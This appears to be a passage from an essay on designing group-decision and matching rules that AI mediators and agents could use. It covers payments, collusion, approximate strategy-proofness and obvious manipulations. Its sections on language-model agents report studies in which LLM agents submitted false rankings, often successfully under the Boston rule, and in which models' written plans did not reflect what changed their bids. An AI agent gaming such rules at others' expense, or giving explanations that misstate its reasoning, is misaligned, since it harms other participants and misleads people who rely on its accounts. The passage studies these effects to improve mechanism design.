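Bob and Carol pay $8 in all, and the assistant can't simply return it. Suppose it gives each of the three an equal share, $2.67. If Ann then claims that A is worth $11.90 to her, B still wins, but Bob and Carol each pay $5.90 and her share rises to $3.93.

A cleverer refund won't solve the problem in general. Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, credit Jerry Green, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Bengt Holmström with showing that only Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rules are both efficient and strategy-proof in auctions of several goods. Green and Laffont's result also covers collective choices like this one, provided people's values can vary freely. Under these rules, the designer can adjust a person's payment only by an amount that doesn't depend on that person's report. A two-person case shows why the payments can't always balance.

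1. Two people choose between A and B. Compared with A, B can be worth any amount more or less to each of them, so Green and Laffont's result applies. The contradiction already appears in the four cases where each person values B at either $1 more or $1 less than A.
2. By that result, each person must end up with the pair's total gain minus a charge that depends only on the other's report.
3. If no money enters or leaves, the two people's final gains add up to the total gain. The two charges must therefore also add up to the total gain.
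4. If both prefer B, the total gain is $2. If both prefer A, the rule keeps A and the total gain is $0. The four charges in these two cases must therefore add up to $2.
5. If the two people disagree, the total gain is $0. There are two ways to disagree, and together they use the same four charges, which must now add up to $0. This is a contradiction.

The surplus has to go to someone outside the group. If the company that runs the assistant keeps it, the company earns more when its users disagree, so it has a reason to ask them divisive questions.

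#### Collusion, wealth and language models

Bob and Carol can avoid paying by exaggerating together.

| Reported values for B | Winner | Bob pays | Carol pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob $6, Carol $6 | B | $4 | $4 |
| Bob $100, Carol $6 | B | $4 | $0 |
| Bob $100, Carol $100 | B | $0 | $0 |

In the last row, neither of them changes the result alone, because the other's $100 already beats Ann's $10. The trick would also work if B were worth only $1 to each of them. They would then gain $2 in total and Ann would lose $10. One person with two accounts could do the same, much like the attackers who fabricate agreement on Community Notes.

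Payments also give more influence to people with more money. A rich person might pay $1,000 to avoid a slight inconvenience and outbid people who care far more. Replacing money with points avoids this but weakens the incentive to be honest, because leftover points are worthless. Some universities use points auctions to allocate courses, and Azevedo and Budish list these auctions among the systems in which people are known to misreport their preferences.

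Some researchers have proposed a payment scheme for language models in which each group states how much it values different behaviours and pays for its effect on the others. In the example, A and B could be two versions of a model that three hospitals will share. Payments are plausible in that case because hospitals have budgets and can put a price on a better model. They make less sense for raters, whom the developer pays to take part.

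AI agents that bid for their owners add another difficulty. Guo (2026) argues in *The Deterministic Horizon* that standard truthful auctions fail for language-model agents whose valuations depend on the prompt. If an agent values B at $6 under one wording of the question and $9 under another, it has no fixed value to report truthfully.

### Strategy-proofness in large groups

Exact strategy-proofness fails if one person can gain a cent by lying in one unlikely case. Azevedo and Budish propose a weaker standard, strategy-proofness in the large. Under this standard, honesty only has to be approximately optimal, with a gain from lying that shrinks towards zero as the group grows. It also only has to be optimal on average, for someone who roughly knows what others want but not their exact reports.

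An auction of government bonds in which every winner pays the same price isn't strategy-proof. Suppose there are two bonds per bidder, and all but one bidder ask for two at $100. If the last bidder asks for one instead of two, a bond goes unsold and the price drops from $100 to zero, however many bidders there are. But nobody would know the other bids so precisely, and in a large auction a bidder who is even slightly unsure of them can expect to have almost no influence on the price. If winners instead pay their own bids, everyone can gain by bidding just above the expected cut-off, even in a large auction.

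This distinction fits the evidence better than exact strategy-proofness does. Azevedo and Budish found evidence of serious misreporting in large markets only for rules that fail even the weaker standard. The Wharton School adopted a course allocation system that meets that standard, and told students that with 1,600 participants they couldn't influence the prices.

For a shared outcome, though, the standard is almost too easy to meet. Azevedo and Budish prove that a rule meets it if nobody ever prefers what someone else receives, which is always true when everyone gets the same language model or the same trip. So with a fixed list of options, any voting rule that treats people alike meets the standard, including the Borda count. These rules meet it only because one vote rarely changes the outcome. If other people choose between two options at random, the chance that one vote decides the result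 is about 8% with 100 other voters and 0.8% with 10,000. Someone who values the result at $100 could still gain up to 80 cents on average by influencing the larger vote, and an AI agent may be able to work out a false ballot for less.

Personal feeds can fail the standard however many users they have. The minority user who skips mainstream videos to avoid being misclassified benefits from skipping them even if her choices don't affect what the feed learns about anyone else.

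### Manipulations that are hard to spot

Another approach is to accept manipulations that people are unlikely to notice. *Obvious manipulations* (Troyan and Morrill, 2020) defines a lie as an obvious manipulation if its worst possible result is better than the worst from honesty, or if its best possible result is better than the best from honesty.

The Boston rule, which many cities have used to assign pupils to schools, fails this test. Schools first give places to pupils who ranked them first, and those places are final. Consider a pupil who can guarantee a place at her second choice by falsely ranking it first. If she ranks honestly and her first choice rejects her, her second choice may already be full, leaving her with neither.

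The Borda count passes in the example of the three friends and four trips. Whatever the third friend reports, her worst possible result is her last choice, D, because D can win if both of the others rank it first. She can get her best possible result, B, by reporting honestly. Her lie therefore isn't obvious, although it works. *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (2021) finds that many voting rules pass, but that some fail when there are many options and few voters, as when a language model drafts 16 statements for a group of five.

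*Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism* (2022) explains that non-obvious manipulability fits people who know which results each report could lead to, but not how those results depend on what others report. Accepting manipulations that such people can't recognise gives a designer more rules to choose from. But *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* (2026) proves that, under a mild assumption about preferences, the standard can't distinguish among reasonable rules for allocating goods. The standard also depends on people's limitations, which an AI agent doesn't share if it can run the rule on thousands of possible combinations of reports.

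#### Computational hardness

Designers have also hoped to protect voting rules by making manipulation hard to compute. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) describes a rule that finds the winner quickly but makes finding a useful lie computationally hard (NP-complete), even for a voter who knows everyone else's preferences. The paper also shows that many standard rules are easy to manipulate. A single voter can work out by hand how to manipulate the Borda count, but Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2014) proved that the problem is NP-hard for two voters working together.

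These results concern the hardest cases as elections grow. With four trips, two friends have only 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings, which a computer can try in a fraction of a second. Larger elections may not be safe either, because a manipulator doesn't need a method that always works. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) describes experiments in which sufficiently large neural networks learned to manipulate every voting rule the researchers examined. The only information the networks received was which option would beat which in a majority vote. *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* (2024) points out that people could use such networks to help them vote.

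### Do people tell the truth when it pays?

A strategy-proof rule makes honesty optimal, but people may not realise that it is. In *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, Li (2024) reviews evidence from the system that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals. The system uses deferred acceptance, in which applicants apply to hospitals in order of preference. Each hospital provisionally keeps the best applicants so far and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. The system isn't exactly strategy-proof because it also accommodates couples, but an applicant has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain by lying.

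Even so, 17% of applicants said in a survey that they had submitted a false ranking. In an experiment with the same procedure and real money, 23% of the recent applicants who took part misreported. In Israel and Hungary, some students ranked a degree course without a scholarship above the same course with a scholarship worth thousands of euros.

People also have some reason to distrust official assurances that honesty is safe. Before economists redesigned the medical matching system, its operators wrongly gave applicants this assurance. Google made a similar mistake about its early advertising auctions.

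#### Making honesty obvious

The way an auction is presented makes a large difference to how people bid. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. In theory, this gives the same result as a second-price auction with sealed bids, since choosing when to quit is like choosing a bid. But in a 1987 experiment that Li describes, the price matched the theoretical prediction in 76% of ascending auctions and at most 20% of sealed ones.

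*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2015) offers an explanation. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if, whenever someone could first depart from honest play, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. Suppose an item is worth $40 to a bidder and the price in an ascending auction has reached $30. If she quits now, she gains nothing, which is also the worst that can happen if she stays in until $40, so she doesn't need to think about the other bidders.

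In a sealed second-price auction, a bidder who values the item at $40 could lose with an honest bid of $40 or win at a price of $30 with a bid of $50, depending on what others bid. To see that bidding $50 is no better, she has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids.

Li tested this with 144 students. In one part of the experiment, groups of four divided cash prizes in a random order of priority. When the students submitted ranked lists in advance, 36.1% of the games ended differently than they would have under optimal play. When the students took turns picking from the remaining prizes, only 7.2% ended differently, although the allocation rule was the same.

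This kind of rule also lets people see that honesty is optimal without knowing how an AI mediator combines everyone's answers. Li proves that they need only a description of their own choices and the results those choices might lead to. In 2017 an American auction bought broadcasting rights from television stations using algorithms that few of the stations could have checked. Each station could still see that it should accept the falling offers until they dropped below the value of its rights. An assistant that uses a language model is at least as hard to inspect, so a fixed price or a simple sequence of choices is easier to trust than a promise that the model rewards honesty.

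The range of such rules is limited. Li shows, for example, that no procedure of this kind can reproduce top trading cycles, a standard method for swapping goods, when three or more people are trading.

#### Language-model agents

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as agents for people looking for jobs, schools or nursery places. Each market had five applicants and five places. The agents knew everyone's preferences, which made manipulation as easy as possible. The table compares how often the agents and people in earlier experiments submitted true rankings.

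| Rule | Strategy-proof | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | About 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | About 70% | 87% |
| Random order of choice | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |

Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance gives some applicants better places by cancelling claims that only block others. People were more honest under this rule than under the strategy-proof one, but the agents were less honest. When the agents misreported under it, their lies often got them a worse place. Under the Boston rule, they lied often and successfully. Gemini was an exception to the general pattern because it told the truth only about 70–90% of the time under top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof but complicated.

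Hoshino and colleagues conclude that markets with AI agents may need stricter guarantees of strategy-proofness than markets with people. Their results support this for the Boston rule, but less clearly for the efficiency-adjusted rule, where agents tried to manipulate more than theory justifies and weren't very good at it. More capable agents might lie less often but more effectively under that rule.

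Agents can also misplay a rule that rewards honesty. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested four older models, chosen because they still made mistakes. In sealed second-price auctions for items worth up to $49, the models bid $2.67 less than the item's value on average. An ascending auction reduced this gap to about $0.50. In deferred acceptance, adding a sentence explaining that a rejection only moves an application to the next choice cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs of schools from 4.2% to 0.2%. Asking the models to think about what other bidders might do made their bids worse.

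The models' explanations were a poor guide to their behaviour. Telling them that a bid affects whether they win but not what they pay reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.95, yet they did not repeat this point in any of the 600 plans they then wrote. An agent's bids are therefore better evidence of how well it is playing than its explanations. More capable models already bid close to the true value, so these errors are likely to shrink, but models' ability to exploit manipulable rules is likely to grow.

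### Is some manipulation harmless?

There is a good argument that manipulation can help everyone, because a lie can show how much someone cares. Suppose three pupils apply to schools X, Y and Z, which have one place each, and a lottery breaks ties. All three pupils rank X first, Y second and Z third. X is worth 100 to each of them and Z is worth 0. Y is worth 20 to the first two pupils and 90 to the third.

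| Rule and reports | First pupil expects | Second pupil expects | Third pupil expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance, everyone honest | 40 | 40 | 63 |
| Boston rule, third pupil ranks Y first | 50 | 50 | 90 |

Under deferred acceptance, everyone has an equal chance of each school. Under the Boston rule, the third pupil can guarantee herself a place at Y by falsely ranking it first. This gives the other two a better chance of getting X, so her lie improves all three pupils' prospects.

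Suppose that Y is also worth 90 to the second pupil, but nobody has told her how the Boston rule works. She honestly ranks X first and still expects 50, compared with 63 under deferred acceptance. The third pupil still expects 90. The better-advised pupil now gains at the expense of one with the same preferences. Li cites Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez for the view that simple, strategy-proof rules level the playing field between people who strategise well and people who don't.

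AI agents could narrow this gap if everyone had an equally good one, but they could also widen it and make it harder to see. In Project Deal, people whose agents used the weaker model got worse prices without noticing. A parent may hear from other parents that a school system rewards tactics, but she can't easily tell that her neighbour's agent uses them better than hers.

Azevedo and Budish prove that, under broad conditions, a large enough group can get approximately what a manipulable rule achieves in equilibrium, without the lies, by using a rule that is strategy-proof in the large. In effect, such a rule gives everyone the benefit of equally good strategising. The Boston rule is one of their examples, so there is little reason to make families in a large school system strategise. The argument for tolerating manipulation is stronger in a small group, where people know each other and have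 similar skills, or where few people would bother to lie.

### Three rival answers

A designer may lose nothing by restricting the domain first. If people have single-peaked preferences over a budget, choosing the median of their preferred amounts is efficient and honesty is optimal, however capable their AI agents are. Every other concession involves some loss, even in favourable cases. But the designer has to know that preferences fit the restriction before asking for them, and preferences seldom fit when the options are whole trips, chatbot answers or statements on public policy.

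Others would give up exact strategy-proofness first and allow small gains from lying, since people may not bother to lie for a small gain. The exact property is very demanding. For example, when two people divide goods efficiently, it leaves one of them with nothing, whereas that person gets something under even the slight relaxation that Schummer studied.

Limiting what a liar can gain doesn't limit the harm to others. In the earlier example of eleven raters, the rater who pretended to care about rhyme gained very little but destroyed almost all of the group's welfare. Keeping gains small is also a weaker deterrent if an agent automatically looks for them in every decision it makes for its owner. A designer who chooses this concession should measure how much one false report can harm everyone else, as well as how much it can benefit the liar.

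The case for giving up efficiency first is simplicity. A posted price is obviously strategy-proof, so people can see that honesty is safe. They don't need good agents, and the group doesn't need to trust the assistant's reasoning. The losses are sometimes moderate, as in the example where a posted price kept 75% of the possible gains from trade. They can be much larger when many raters choose among a great many answers, because a strategy-proof rule that uses only rankings may then guarantee almost none of the best possible welfare.

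### Group size, stakes and a fallback

An assistant should usually give up efficiency first if the group has a known, acceptable fallback, such as last year's holiday, a price the two sides have already agreed on, or the current version of a language model. The assistant can propose one change and keep the fallback unless everyone accepts, as in the mediated domain sales. The fallback limits the loss from a missed improvement, and each person can see why they should vote honestly. But as in those sales, people can still gain by lying before the proposal is made, unless the proposal doesn't depend on what they say.

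Giving everyone a veto works only in small groups. Suppose each person has a 90% chance of liking a proposal, independently of the others. Five people will all accept it 59% of the time, 20 people 12% of the time, and 100 people almost never. A larger group can instead hold a majority vote between the fallback and a single alternative, which is also strategy-proof. The minority then loses the protection of a veto, so majority voting suits choices where being outvoted does little harm.

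Some groups have no fallback, but a mediator can create one. For instance, two heirs can each start with half of everything and trade at a fixed rate. If the question is about a single quantity, such as a budget, and past decisions suggest that everyone's preferences are single-peaked, restricting the domain is even better, with or without a fallback.

For a large group with no fallback and many possible outcomes, exact strategy-proofness requires sacrificing too much. A developer who trains a model on thousands of people's ratings should give it up first and accept small gains from lying, as long as the stakes for each person are low. The developer can reduce the harm by limiting each rater's influence, preventing people from opening extra accounts, and keeping each rater's labels private from the others. These measures make lies less effective and harder to plan, though they don't make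 honesty optimal.

The answer changes if a model's advice could affect an election or a company's profits, because organised groups then have enough to gain to pay for good agents and many accounts. In that case, the developer can prepare two versions of the disputed behaviour and let verified users vote between them, which leaves a lone voter nothing to gain by lying. This method gives up every compromise that neither version contains, gives the developer a great deal of power over the result, and doesn't stop people from buying votes.

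Friends choosing a film for the evening have little at stake and will meet again, so they can take turns choosing. Each choice is dictatorial, but everyone knows whose turn it is, and over several evenings they all have an equal say.
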